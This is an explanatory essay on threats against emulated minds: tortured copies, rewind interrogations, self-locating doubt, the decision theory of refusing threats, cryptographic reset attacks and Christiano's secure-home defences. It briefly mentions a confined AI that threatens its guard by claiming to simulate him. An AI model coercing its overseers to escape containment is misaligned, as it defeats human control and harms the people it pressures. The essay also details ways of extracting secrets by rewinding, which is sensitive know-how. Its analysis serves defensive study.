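# Threats against copyable minds: tortured copies, rerun interrogations and blackmail by simulated suffering

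## Three threats that depend on copying the target

A copyable mind is a mind run by a computer, such as an emulated human brain, whose complete state an operator can save, copy and run again. No such human mind exists yet, but cryptographers, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed for more than thirty years what someone hostile could do with one, because copying allows some kinds of coercion that are impossible against a person with a human body. An attacker could torture copies of a person he cannot reach. He could question the same person a thousand times, each time as if it were the first, or leave her unable to tell whether she is the person he wants to coerce or a copy he controls.

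The problem belongs mostly to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and partly to the philosophy of mind, because much depends on whether a copy can suffer and how anyone could know that she is not a copy. Some writers propose technical limits on how often anyone can run a mind. Others disagree about whether the target should give in, refuse every such demand, or refuse while keeping a fallback for attackers who carry out their threats anyway.

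### What it means to copy a mind

A computer running a mind holds a full description of it at each moment, including the state of every simulated neuron and connection. Saving that description produces a snapshot, and anyone who loads the snapshot on a second machine has made a copy. Here, "original" means the instance from which the attacker wants something, and "copy" means any duplicate made from its saved state. The two share every memory and intention at the instant of copying, then diverge as different things happen to them.

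Rewinding means restarting a mind from a snapshot, so that it remembers nothing that happened after the snapshot was taken and notices no gap in its memory. If the snapshot was taken at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, every run seems to the mind to begin at that moment, so it can't tell the fortieth run from the first.

A convincing imitation of a person need not be a copy in this sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that caused them, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model will most likely make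 something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. An attacker therefore can't use a diary-trained model to learn a password that isn't in the diary.

Storing a copy might not be very hard. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for a model of a mouse brain. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need between one and three petabytes, which a large data centre can easily hold. But this figure assumes much-simplified neurons, and nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation would need.

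Making the first copy is the hard part. The largest piece of human brain that researchers had mapped down to its synapses by 2025 measured about one cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it. The mapping also destroys the tissue, so with present methods a person could be emulated only after death. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports that scientists think they could emulate the brains of the zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years, and a human brain in perhaps a few decades. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a different kind of project, a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*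 (2026). Imaging from outside the skull does not resolve single neurons, so the twin, if it works, will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

Current AI models meet the mechanical part of the definition, since an operator can run many instances of one model and restart a conversation from any earlier point. People disagree about whether such a system can suffer. In the podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, Hughes and Eisikovits discuss machine suffering as one of the ethical problems that digital duplicates would raise.

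### Torturing copies to apply pressure

In the strict sense, an attacker makes a threat when it tells a target that it will do harm unless the target meets a demand, and doing the harm would not otherwise be worthwhile for the attacker.

A hostage simulation is a simulated mind whose suffering is used to put pressure on someone else. Suppose an engineer, herself an emulation on a well-guarded computer, knows the master password of a bank. A thief steals last month's backup of her, starts fifty copies from it and torments them. He writes to her that he will stop when she sends the password. He needs the snapshot and enough computing power to run fifty copies. He also needs her to believe him, which is difficult because letting one copy answer a question about a private memory would prove only that he has the snapshot, not that he is running fifty copies or that they are in pain. She must also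 care what happens to the copies. If she regards them as strangers, or as mere programs, the thief may do better to send the threat to her husband.

If the engineer were a human who had never been scanned, the thief would have no copy of her to hurt and could not reach her behind her guards. He could kidnap a relative, but he would then have only one hostage, whose disappearance the police could investigate and whose body could bear only so much. Copies don't have these limits. The thief can run as many as the available hardware allows and restore each one from the snapshot after any injury.

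A copyable mind's exposure to these threats therefore depends a good deal on ordinary computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie the technology's risks to the balance of power between attackers and defenders of computers. They conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processing time, and destabilising if processing time is easy to steal. They had geopolitics in mind more than blackmail, but someone stealing a mind to run it would also mainly need stored data and processing time, and people already steal both.

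A blackmailer who has to pay for the hardware has a reason to stop, because running fifty minds costs money and tormenting them earns none unless somebody gives in. Much of the later argument therefore concerns whether a target known to refuse would receive such threats at all.

### Repeating an interrogation until it works

The thief might leave the engineer alone and use a rewind interrogation on a copy, questioning it, rewinding it and questioning it differently until one run gives the answer. He loads the snapshot and threatens the copy, but it says nothing. He rewinds it and poses as a colleague with an urgent problem. He then rewinds it again and claims that the bank has already collapsed, so the password no longer matters. The copy tells him the password on the four-hundredth run.

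Rerunning an interrogation requires a snapshot of the target's mind, computing power and control over everything the copy sees and hears. The thief also needs a way to check the answer, such as trying the password. He depends less on being believed than a blackmailer does. If a story fails, he loses one run and can start again with a copy that doesn't remember the lie.

A human prisoner remembers earlier interrogations. Once she has caught one person posing as a colleague, she is more likely to distrust the next, and each failed trick makes another harder to play. She also tires, falls ill and may die, so her captor has a limited number of attempts and cannot undo a bad one. Drugs that cause amnesia would make her somewhat more like a copy that can be reset, but they do not return her body and brain to an exact earlier state.

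A rewind interrogation does not have to involve a threat in the strict sense, because the interrogator may never announce any harm. A firm resolve never to give in to threats therefore does not protect a copy that believes its interrogator is a friend.

### Making the target doubt that she is the original

In the remaining case, the thief uses copies to change what the engineer believes about herself. She receives a message: "I am running a copy of you, in a copy of your office, and it is reading these words now. If it does not send the password within ten minutes, I will torture it." The threat can work even if the engineer cares nothing for her copies. The copy also remembers her life, sees her office and believes it is the original, so she cannot tell from these things whether she is the copy and faces torture herself.

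Philosophers describe her predicament using credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Certainty is credence 1, and someone about to toss a fair coin has credence 0.5 in heads. Most credences are about what the world is like, but some are about one's own place in it. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) give the example of learning the time from a watch and then finding out that the watch is broken. Self-locating uncertainty means not knowing which person one is or what moment it is, even when one knows everything else about the world. The engineer may be certain that exactly two minds are reading the message, one in the bank and one in the thief's machine, and still not know which she is.

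This is the hardest of the attacks to set up. The snapshot has to be recent. A copy made from last month's backup would lack the past month's memories, so an engineer who has them and knows the date of the theft can work out that she is the original. The thief also has to reproduce her surroundings as well as her mind. Above all, she must believe him, since a message from a known liar gives her little reason to think that any copy exists. A person who knows that nobody could have scanned her can ignore the message.

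Forgetting alone can also produce such doubt in an ordinary human being. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga describes O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at one, he should be unsure of the time, because he knows that he would remember no earlier awakening at two either. Anyone who did this to O'Leary on purpose would already have him locked in the car, but copying would let an attacker raise the same doubt in someone he cannot physically reach.

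### How the idea developed

On 1 June 1993, Steve Witham posted *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?* to the mailing lists of the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, and the extropians, who looked forward to technologies such as uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Witham (1993) asked how a program could verify that it had privacy, and whether an uploaded person could stop "the bad guys" from "torturing information out of the copy". In the defender's favour, he assumed strong encryption, tamper-proof computers and operating systems with proven protection between programs, and he was willing to suppose that nobody could decode a memorised secret from a dump of the upload's memory.

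That last assumption explains why an attacker would interrogate a copy. An attacker who can read a password directly from a stored state doesn't need to question anyone. Torture and trickery become useful when he can run a mind but cannot interpret its contents. Witham called the question "tough" even under his own best assumptions, and did not answer it.

Elga's paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2002 and in a journal in 2004, presents a threat against a duplicate as a problem about belief. In it, a villain learns that his enemies hold a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who writes on the risks of AI, described a threat made by a confined AI that claims to be simulating its own guard.

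The best-known picture of a copied person comes from "Lena", a 2021 short story by the British programmer and author qntm, written as an encyclopedia entry from later this century. Muffett's *As a friend described it* reproduces the opening, in which researchers in 2031 take a snapshot of a neurology graduate, Miguel Acevedo, that becomes "the earliest executable image of a human brain". The people who run his copies want labour from them. In *Lena by qntm (2021)*, an online discussion of the story, one reader finds it odd that they secure his cooperation afresh every time they start him, when they could do it once and save the result. An interrogator can do the same, saving a copy once it is compliant and starting every later session from that state. The same reader warns against taking the technology literally and reads "Lena" as a parable about slavery and labour rights. Later in 2021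 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a cryptographic "home" that would let a digital person control its surroundings and prevent unauthorised copying and rewinding.

### Precommitment and two theories of choice

Someone who expects threats can prepare for them with precommitment or a refusal policy. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an action one might later prefer not to take. For example, a government can outlaw ransom payments by its own officials to stop them from paying when a hostage's life is at stake and they may badly want to. A refusal policy is a settled disposition, adopted before any threat, never to give in to threats. A copy inherits the target's dispositions, so an attacker who holds a snapshot can threaten a copy and see whether it refuses, instead of relying on the target's word that she will.

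Two theories of rational choice differ on what the engineer should do when the threat reaches her. Suppose she would lose 10 units by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The thief first tests the threat on a copy of her, and he sends it to her only if the copy gives in. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that causes the best outcome, given what is already fixed. By the time the engineer receives the threat, the test is over and she can't change its result, so she compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100 and gives in.

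Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The thief runs that procedure when testing the copy. If it outputs "give in", the copy gives in, the thief sends the threat and she loses 10. If it outputs "refuse", the copy refuses, the thief sends nothing and she loses nothing. Under FDT, she should therefore refuse.

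The theories agree more than this suggests. Before the thief has his snapshot, a follower of CDT would also commit to refusing, because the commitment would cause the copy to refuse and the test to fail. The theories disagree once the snapshot exists, but even then, an engineer who suspects she may be the copy under test has a causal reason to refuse if she cares what happens to the original, because refusing may stop the thief from sending the real threat.

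The case for refusing also depends on how likely the thief is to threaten a refuser anyway and then do the harm. If that probability is *q*, the average loss is 100*q* from refusing, compared with 10 from giving in, so with these numbers refusing is the better policy only if *q* is below one in ten.

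## How rerunning an interrogation extracts a secret

A policy of refusing to give in to threats does little against a thief who lies instead. In a rewind interrogation, he can question copies of the engineer as many times as his resources allow, and he needs only one of them to say the password.

### One cycle of the interrogation

The thief loads the snapshot of the engineer's mind and chooses what the copy will see when it wakes, perhaps the engineer's own office on an ordinary morning. A fake colleague calls about a failed payment and asks for the password. The copy wonders aloud why the colleague didn't use the emergency line, and hangs up. The thief records the exchange, reloads the snapshot, and has the colleague begin the next call by complaining that the emergency line is down.

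The thief doesn't have to wait for one run to end before starting another. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, the cryptographers Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) study the same advantage in programs that prove things to each other. Their adversary can clone a program and talk to all the clones at once, using one clone's messages to decide what to ask another. The clones have no information about the other conversations or the cloning. With fifty machines, the thief can hold fifty conversations, and if one copy reveals a detail, such as a nickname for her manager, he can use it in the other forty-nine.

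What the thief learns from the copies also works on the original. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that someone could experiment on exact copies to find a mind's psychological weaknesses and perfect attacks on its whole "copy clan". Suppose the bank changed the password last week. No copy from last month's backup knows the new one, but the thief can rehearse a phone call on the copies until it nearly always works, then make it once to the engineer herself.

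Rewinding erases a copy's memory of a run, but the run still happened. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, a thief who inflicts pain in each of a thousand runs causes a thousand episodes of pain, although no copy remembers more than one.

### How many runs it takes

If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The first success takes 1/*p* runs on average.

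| Chance of success per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 |

Someone who would fall for only one such call in a thousand is careful by ordinary standards, since few people receive a thousand such calls in a career. But a thief with fifty machines running at human speed can make 2,995 twenty-minute calls in about twenty hours.

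The interrogator can do much better if he takes a new snapshot of the copy after each partial success. Say that the copy must first accept that the caller is a colleague, then that the emergency is real, and then that the rules allow an exception, and that each step succeeds with a probability of 0.01. If he starts from the beginning after every failure, all three steps succeed in one run in a million on average. Most runs end at the first step, so this takes an average of 1,010,100 attempts at single steps. If he restarts from the latest snapshot instead, he never has to repeat a step that has succeeded. Each step then takes 100 attempts on average, or 300 in all.

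The saving depends on whether the interrogator can recognise a partial success. If a copy only pretends to believe the caller, the interrogator may save a state from which no later step can succeed, so he would need to keep older snapshots to go back to.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the cryptographic "home" for digital people, warned that an attacker could expose one snapshot to a billion different inputs until one produced the response he wanted. Even if a person is guarded in almost every situation, the attacker needs only one lapse, which he can build on. To keep the chance of any lapse in a billion independent attempts below 1%, she would have to yield to fewer than about one in a hundred billion inputs, and it's hard to see how she could know her rate was that low.

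### When two answers are enough

In some cryptographic protocols, a thief needs only two runs from one snapshot to extract a secret with certainty, although a single run reveals nothing useful. The standard example is a protocol that Claus-Peter Schnorr invented in the 1980s. *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017), a primer on a cryptography blog, explains it step by step. Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows a secret number *a* without revealing it. She picks a fresh random number *k* and sends Bob a disguised form of it, which commits her to *k*. Bob replies with a random challenge *c*. Alice answers with the remainder when *ac* + *k* is divided by a fixed prime number, and Bob checks her answer against her public key and the disguised *k*.

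In a small example, the prime is 11, Alice's secret *a* is 7 and her random value *k* is 3. Bob sends the challenge 2. Alice calculates 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, divides by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, 6. Bob now knows that 2*a* + *k* leaves 6 on division by 11, but every possible secret fits that with some value of *k*. If *a* were 1, *k* would be 4; if *a* were 2, *k* would be 2. Bob could work out *a* if he could undo the disguise on *k*. He could do that by trial and error with numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.

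Now let Bob rewind Alice to the moment after she committed herself to *k*, and send 5 instead. She works out 7 × 5 + 3 = 38, which leaves 5. Bob has two equations with the same *k* in both:

2*a* + *k* = 6 (modulo 11)

5*a* + *k* = 5 (modulo 11)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3*a* = −1, which is the same as 10 modulo 11. Only *a* = 7 satisfies this, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 10. Alice answered both challenges exactly as the protocol requires.

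The property that makes Schnorr's protocol a proof of knowledge also causes this weakness. A proof that someone *knows* a secret has to rule out people who could pass without knowing it. Cryptographers do this by showing that a knowledge extractor exists, an algorithm that can recover the secret from any successful prover if it can rewind her. As Wikström explains, Schnorr's protocol has special soundness, which means that anyone can efficiently compute the secret from two accepted conversations with the same first message and different challenges. In ordinary use nobody can rewind Alice, so the extractor exists only inside the security proof. But *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) points out that an attacker who can reset the prover can run the extractor himself. Its example is a smart card that returns to its initial state when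 someone disconnects its battery. The attacker can't read the card's memory, but he can still extract the secret. He is in much the same position as a thief who can run a mind but cannot interpret its contents, the case Witham had in mind.

An older protocol is closer to an interrogation because it leaks its secret in small pieces. The prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. In each round she shuffles the colours, covers every point and lets the verifier uncover two connected ones. He sees two different colours, but he can't combine what he learns across rounds because she reshuffles before each one. If he can reset her, the shuffle stays the same. Canetti and colleagues show that he can then uncover a different pair each time and recover the entire colouring in a number of runs roughly proportional to the number of points.

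The engineer could lose her password in the same way. Suppose it is an eight-digit number, and she would answer one harmless-sounding yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it is above fifty million, but would become suspicious at a second. A person with a body who answers only one gives away very little. But a thief with a snapshot of the engineer can ask a different question in each run, and each copy will give the one answer she thinks is safe. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one number from a hundred million, so he needs twenty-seven runs to get the password.

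The comparison is limited because a copy of the engineer can lie or hang up, while Alice's program has to answer every proper challenge correctly.

### Checking what the copies reveal

According to *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009), a blog post on the work of the economist Roger Koppl, he argued that torture extracts information only if the investigators can recognise the truth when they hear it and can credibly commit to stopping once they have heard it. He thought governments could not meet these conditions. A thief after a password can easily meet the first, because he can check the password by typing it in.

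How much that helps depends on how many passwords he can try. Suppose the copies give the true password in 1 run out of 1,000 and a false one in 50 out of 1,000. After 2,995 runs, he has about 3 true answers and 150 false ones. If he has stolen an encrypted file that the password opens, he can test every answer. If the bank locks the account after three wrong guesses, he has only about a 6% chance of getting in by picking three answers at random.

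The thief might improve those odds by comparing the copies' answers. If every false answer is improvised, the 150 false numbers will mostly differ, while the true one turns up about three times. He can then spot the password without testing any of them. Police do something similar when they question suspects in separate rooms, but suspects know about each other and may have agreed on a story. Copies can't consult each other after the snapshot, and may not suspect that others exist.

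The copies share everything from before they were copied. If the engineer decided years ago to give any extortionist her childhood telephone number, her copies will all give that number. Even without a plan, copies under similar pressure may well invent the same lie. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the copies heard very different stories, and no evidence when they received identical inputs, because they were bound to agree. Cross-checking can expose improvised lies, but it can't expose rehearsed lies or an honest mistake that all the copies share.

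The thief can't immediately check the answers to some questions, such as whether the bank's chief executive will resign next year. Even if a thousand copies agree, he learns only what the engineer believed, or was prepared to say, on the day of the backup.

### Whether torture works better on a copy

An interrogator can vary the runs with deception or pain. Economists have studied how much information torture can extract from a human prisoner, and some of the limits they found depend on the fact that a human can't be reset to an earlier state and interrogated again.

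*Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models a torturer who initially believes with probability μ₀ that his suspect has information. In each period he demands some of it and, if he doesn't get it, tortures the suspect until the period ends. This causes the suspect pain Δ and the torturer a loss *c*, which might stand for moral repugnance, the risk of prosecution or time he could have spent on somebody else. The suspect can reveal information in portions of any size, and each portion harms him as much as it benefits the torturer. The torturer can check whatever he hears, so a false confession counts as silence.

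If the torturer could bind himself in advance, he would demand an amount *y* and commit to torturing the suspect for *y*/Δ periods if the suspect stayed silent. An informed suspect would then do no better by holding out. The torturer's expected gain would be *y* × [μ₀ − (1 − μ₀)*c*/Δ], where the subtracted term reflects his expected loss from torturing someone who has nothing to tell.

But the torturer can't commit himself, for two reasons. Once a suspect talks, he has shown that he knows something, which gives the torturer a reason to demand more, so the suspect may decide not to start. Staying silent also makes a suspect look more and more innocent, until torturing him no longer seems worthwhile, and an informed suspect who foresees this has a reason to wait. If an informed suspect confesses in a given period with probability *q*, a period of silence lowers the torturer's probability that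 the suspect is informed from μ to μ(1 − *q*)/(1 − μ*q*). If μ and *q* are both a half, it falls to a third.

Baliga and Ely prove that the torturer will use at most *K* periods of torture, where *K* is the largest whole number *k* for which

(1 − μ₀) × [*c*/(Δ + *c*) + *c*/(2Δ + *c*) + … + *c*/(*k*Δ + *c*)] ≤ μ₀.

The value of the secret doesn't appear in this condition. When μ₀ is 1/2 and *c* equals Δ, the terms in the bracket are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum must not exceed 1, so *K* is 2. However many lives the information might save, the torturer can't extract more than the suspect would give up to avoid two periods of pain. If the torturer can reconsider more often, each period becomes shorter but *K* stays the same, so the value of torture to him approaches zero.

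A password is even harder to extract, because half of it is useless. Baliga and Ely's example is the combination that defuses a bomb. In the last period before the bomb goes off, the suspect faces only one more period of pain if he refuses, and the secret is worth more to him than avoiding that pain, so he refuses. The torturer foresees this and doesn't torture him in that period. The same reasoning applies to the period before, and so on back to the beginning, so there is no torture at all.

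These results assume that suspects work out their best reply under torture. *Torture Is Not a Game*, which criticises a different formal model, argues that treating torture mainly as strategy between two players is doubtful, and that such models might encourage officials to try to perfect it. The same doubt applies to Baliga and Ely's model, which is more useful for showing which obstacles a torturer faces than for predicting what any prisoner would do.

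Torturing a copy still has costs for the torturer, but they could be much smaller. If *c* is a tenth of Δ in the example above, *K* rises from 2 to about 14,400, and as *c* approaches zero the cap disappears. For a thief who has no conscience and pays only for electricity, *c* may be close to zero even before he rewinds the copy.

The thief also has less reason to give up on a silent copy. He knows that the engineer has the password, so silence doesn't suggest ignorance. If he were unsure, silence would still be evidence that she doesn't know it, but he would take much longer to give up. Say he thinks there is a 50% chance that she knows the password, an informed copy yields in one run out of a thousand, the password is worth a million dollars to him and each run costs ten dollars. He should continue until the probability that she knows it falls to 1%, which takes about 4,600 silent runs.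 For a password worth ten million dollars, he should continue for about 6,900 runs. The secret's value therefore affects how long he continues. It doesn't in Baliga and Ely's model, because their suspect decides how long to hold out by anticipating when the torturer will stop. A copy that can't tell the fortieth run from the first can't do this across runs.

The limit on the total amount of information no longer holds if the thief can extract the secret in parts. A copy that would give up one small fact to avoid a period of pain will do so in every run, and the thief can demand a different fact each time. No copy learns that the others have already given up the rest.

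But rewinding doesn't make the thief's promises any more believable. A copy can work out that he will want more after the first answer, whether or not it remembers giving one. An operator who can pause a mind at any moment is also much like a torturer who can reconsider continuously, who gains the least from threats. And if the secret is all-or-nothing and the copy reasons as Baliga and Ely's suspect does, it will refuse in the first run and, for the same reasons, in every other run.

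In the versions of the model where torture has some value, the informed suspect confesses with a certain probability in each period. A thief who controls the random numbers inside a simulated mind could rerun that period until the suspect confessed. A suspect who knew this could happen would do better never to leave confession to chance. On the whole, rewinding seems to add more to deception than to torture, at least against someone who reasons carefully about threats, because the copy has to believe a lie only once. A torturer still has to give the copy a reason to talk, and rerunning the interrogation doesn't change its best reasons for staying silent.

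### Where the method fails

A deterministic copy will say the same thing every time it runs from the same snapshot with the same inputs and random numbers. Repeating a run exactly therefore gives the thief no new chance of success, although the calculation with *p* treats every run as one. He can get a different answer only by changing something, such as a word, the light in the room or the random numbers. So *p* is the share of his variations that would work, and it depends on how inventive he is. Determinism also helps him, because he can change a single word, hold everything else fixed and see exactly what difference the word makes.

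The runs are also unlikely to be independent. A thousand versions of the failed-payment story may all fail for the same reason, such as the engineer never discussing passwords by telephone. Uncertainty about her character matters even more. Suppose the thief thinks there is a 50% chance that she yields in one run out of 500 and a 50% chance that she never yields. His chance on the first run is one in a thousand, as before. But after 2,995 runs his overall chance of success is just under 50%, where the simple formula gives 95%, and further runs hardly improve it. If all of them have failed, he should be more than 99% sure that she will never tell him.

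Some programs can keep a secret however often they are reset, but it is unclear whether a person could. Canetti and colleagues constructed proofs that, on standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, reveal nothing except the truth of the statement, however often an adversary resets the prover. Bellare and colleagues showed that a device can identify itself safely under reset by signing whatever documents the verifier sends, using a suitable signature scheme that needs neither fresh random numbers nor memory of earlier sessions. An attacker who rewinds such a device learns nothing he couldn't have learned by asking it to sign another document.

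A human mind comes with no proof of that kind. The closest substitute is a simple habit, such as ending any conversation in which somebody asks for the password. The habit works only if the copy recognises the request, and Christiano's billion inputs are meant to find a story in which it fails to. An attacker could search in the same way for a run in which someone who has a policy of refusing threats gives in to one. Christiano's answer was to prevent the attacker from rerunning the mind at all.

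Sometimes a copy can't reveal the secret because it doesn't have it. The original may have forgotten it, or the bank may have changed it since the backup. The bank could also split the password between the engineer and a colleague, so that no number of runs of her snapshot would produce the colleague's half.

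## The view that protection must come from limiting how often a mind can be run

Anyone who could try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit PIN would find the right one, so a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. On the view behind Paul Christiano's proposal, somebody has to limit the number of attempts on a copyable mind in the same way, because no person's resolve will hold through a billion of them.

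A limit on attempts can protect even an engineer of ordinary judgment. If one story in a thousand would fool her, a thief with three attempts has about a 0.3% chance of success. If she were ten times as gullible, his chance would still be only about 3%.

A strict limit would also remove most of what makes the other two threats possible. A thief who can't start a second run can't torment fifty copies, and an engineer who knows this has no reason to wonder whether she is one of them. She also doesn't have to decide which theory of rational choice is correct. The limit prevents suffering by preventing the runs in which it would occur, whereas a resolve to refuse protects copies only if it deters attackers.

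Software can't impose such a limit by itself, because people can always copy it and run it again. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum make this point at the start of *One-Time Programs* (2008), which proposes programs that a user can run only once. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in a 2022 blog post of the same name that a user can run the program, wipe the machine, reinstall the software and run it on a different input. Reinstalling the program also resets any counter inside it. The limit therefore has to depend on something the thief can't reset, such as a physical device or another party who takes part in every run.

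### A home that the attacker can't enter

*Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano 2021) describes a cryptographic home meant to protect a digital person even if an enemy already has her code. She lives in a virtual home whose every detail she controls, and she decides whether and how to hear messages from outside. She can visit a world that someone else runs and leave when she likes. Nobody else can alter her mental state or her simulated body, and she can pause herself for as long as she wants.

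Christiano would build the home by joining its software to the mind's and applying indistinguishability obfuscation to the result. This technique scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. More precisely, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The person then distributes the scrambled version and destroys every unprotected copy of herself.

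Obfuscation applies to a fixed calculation, but a mind runs for years, so the obfuscated part is a controller that advances the mind one step at a time. Between steps, the mind's state is stored on the operator's disk, encrypted and signed with a key that exists only inside the controller. To run the next step, the operator gives the controller this state and a new input. The controller checks the signature, decrypts the state, computes the step, and returns the new state, encrypted and signed, along with any output from the mind. If the operator changes even one digit of the stored state, the controller rejects it because the signature no longer matches.

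A thief who stole the engineer in this form couldn't put her in a fake office or hurt her. He could only send her messages, and she would know they came from outside. But he could save the encrypted state before each message and return to it afterwards, so he could try a billion stories. One of them might persuade her to hand over her source code, which would undo all the protection. Christiano suggests that she might give herself no way to inspect that code.

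Christiano estimates that obfuscation currently slows a calculation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. At ten billion, a machine that could otherwise run the engineer at human speed would take about 317 years to run one second of her experience. He doubts that research will ever make obfuscation fast enough for a whole mind, so he would move most of the work outside the controller. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, might slow that work by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The controller could instead leave the work to an untrusted computer and check a proof that it was done correctly. He guesses that this might slow the work by a factor closer to two than to a hundred. He wouldn't be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of two, but he also finds ten or ten thousand quite plausible. At ten thousand, one day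 of life would take about 27 years. He expects that some digital people will eventually be able to use such a home, but that most never will.

### Holding a mind to a single timeline

A single-timeline guarantee is a technical assurance that a mind can be run forward only once from each state. Christiano describes several ways to add one to the home.

The simplest method uses a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the counter's current number, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if the signed number matches the step the mind has reached.

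Suppose the engineer has reached step 40 when the thief seizes both her computer and the device. He saves her encrypted state and tries his first story, which the device signs as input 40. She hangs up. He can restore the saved state, but his only signed input for step 40 is the story that just failed, and replaying it makes her hang up again. The device will sign his next story only as input 41, and at step 41 the engineer remembers the first call. Like an ordinary con artist with a single victim, he has to deceive someone who can learn from his earlier attempts.

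The engineer can still copy herself deliberately by starting the copy with the public key of a second device. She could also replace the device with a counter on a trusted company's server, but every new input would then have to make a round trip to that server. Either way, she has to trust somebody outside, which Christiano calls the critical ingredient.

A limit also works only if the thief can't reset the counter. An iPhone 5c imposes longer and longer waits after wrong passcodes, up to an hour, and can erase its data after ten. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, got round the limit by unsoldering the phone's memory chip, copying its contents and later restoring them, which also restored the used-up attempts. He used cheap parts from local electronics distributors. Earlier that year, when the FBI wanted to open a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c, its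 director had told reporters that the technique didn't work.

Simpler hardware gives an attacker less to exploit. The device that Goldwasser and colleagues designed for their one-time programs stores two keys and does no calculation. The user picks one key, the device reveals it, and the other is lost for good. The design needs a single tamper-proof bit to record that somebody has used the device, and memory that leaks nothing unless the device reads it.

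Christiano would build a timeline from many of these devices. At each step, the operator supplies an input and the serial numbers of a hundred fresh devices for the next step. The controller puts all this through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes unpredictably when the data change. The string has a hundred binary digits, one for each device assigned to the current step, and the operator must produce the secret that matches each digit. With only three devices, the thief's first story might give 0, 1, 1 and his second 0, 0, 1. To use the second, he would need the "0" secret from the middle device, which has already revealed its "1" secret and lost the other.

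With a hundred devices, two given stories will require the same secrets less than once in 10³⁰ cases. A thief who could compare about 10¹⁵ wordings in advance might well find a matching pair, which would give him one extra attempt, so a careful designer would use more than a hundred. Even at a hundred devices per input, an engineer who took in one new input a second would use 8.6 million devices a day, although Green's post notes that one USB token might contain thousands. As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built the hardware, and he and his colleagues were trying to assemble an equivalent from the attempt counters in existing phones and cloud services.

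Quantum mechanics might make it unnecessary to trust a manufacturer. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a small quantum computer could hold a secret that can't be duplicated. In Christiano's sketch, the controller requires the quantum computer to change this secret irreversibly before each step and to prove that it has done so. A thief who rewinds the controller still can't restore the earlier secret. Christiano gave the idea at least 85% odds of working, but he called it much sketchier than the rest and said an expert would need to fill in one of the steps. It would fail against someone whose quantum computer was large enough to run the entire home. It also wouldn't protect a snapshot taken before the secret existed, because a thief could copy that snapshot many times and set up a new secret for each copy.

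Cryptographers had already begun work on something close to the missing step. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) defines a signature made with a quantum key that can sign only one message and is destroyed in the process. If each message also names the next key, the signatures form a numbered chain, and nobody can go back to sign a different message at an earlier number. A controller that accepted inputs only from such a chain would have its counter without a trusted device.

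The 2020 security proof contained a critical flaw. Shmueli and Zhandry repaired it in 2025 and gave the first concrete construction (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*). In *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025) then made the quantum key much smaller, so that its size grows with the square of the desired security level instead of the fourth power. At a common security level of 128, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the key from about 268 million quantum bits to about 16,000.

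The quantum part of Christiano's sketch therefore looks sounder than it did in 2021. The whole home still needs almost as much computation as before, because these signatures depend on the same kind of obfuscation. Muraleedharan and colleagues worked out quantum circuits for the scheme but left out the obfuscation, since even the best current methods add too much overhead. The scheme also still requires some trust, because a trusted party is meant to generate its public parameters, though only once, at the start.

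### What a captor can still do

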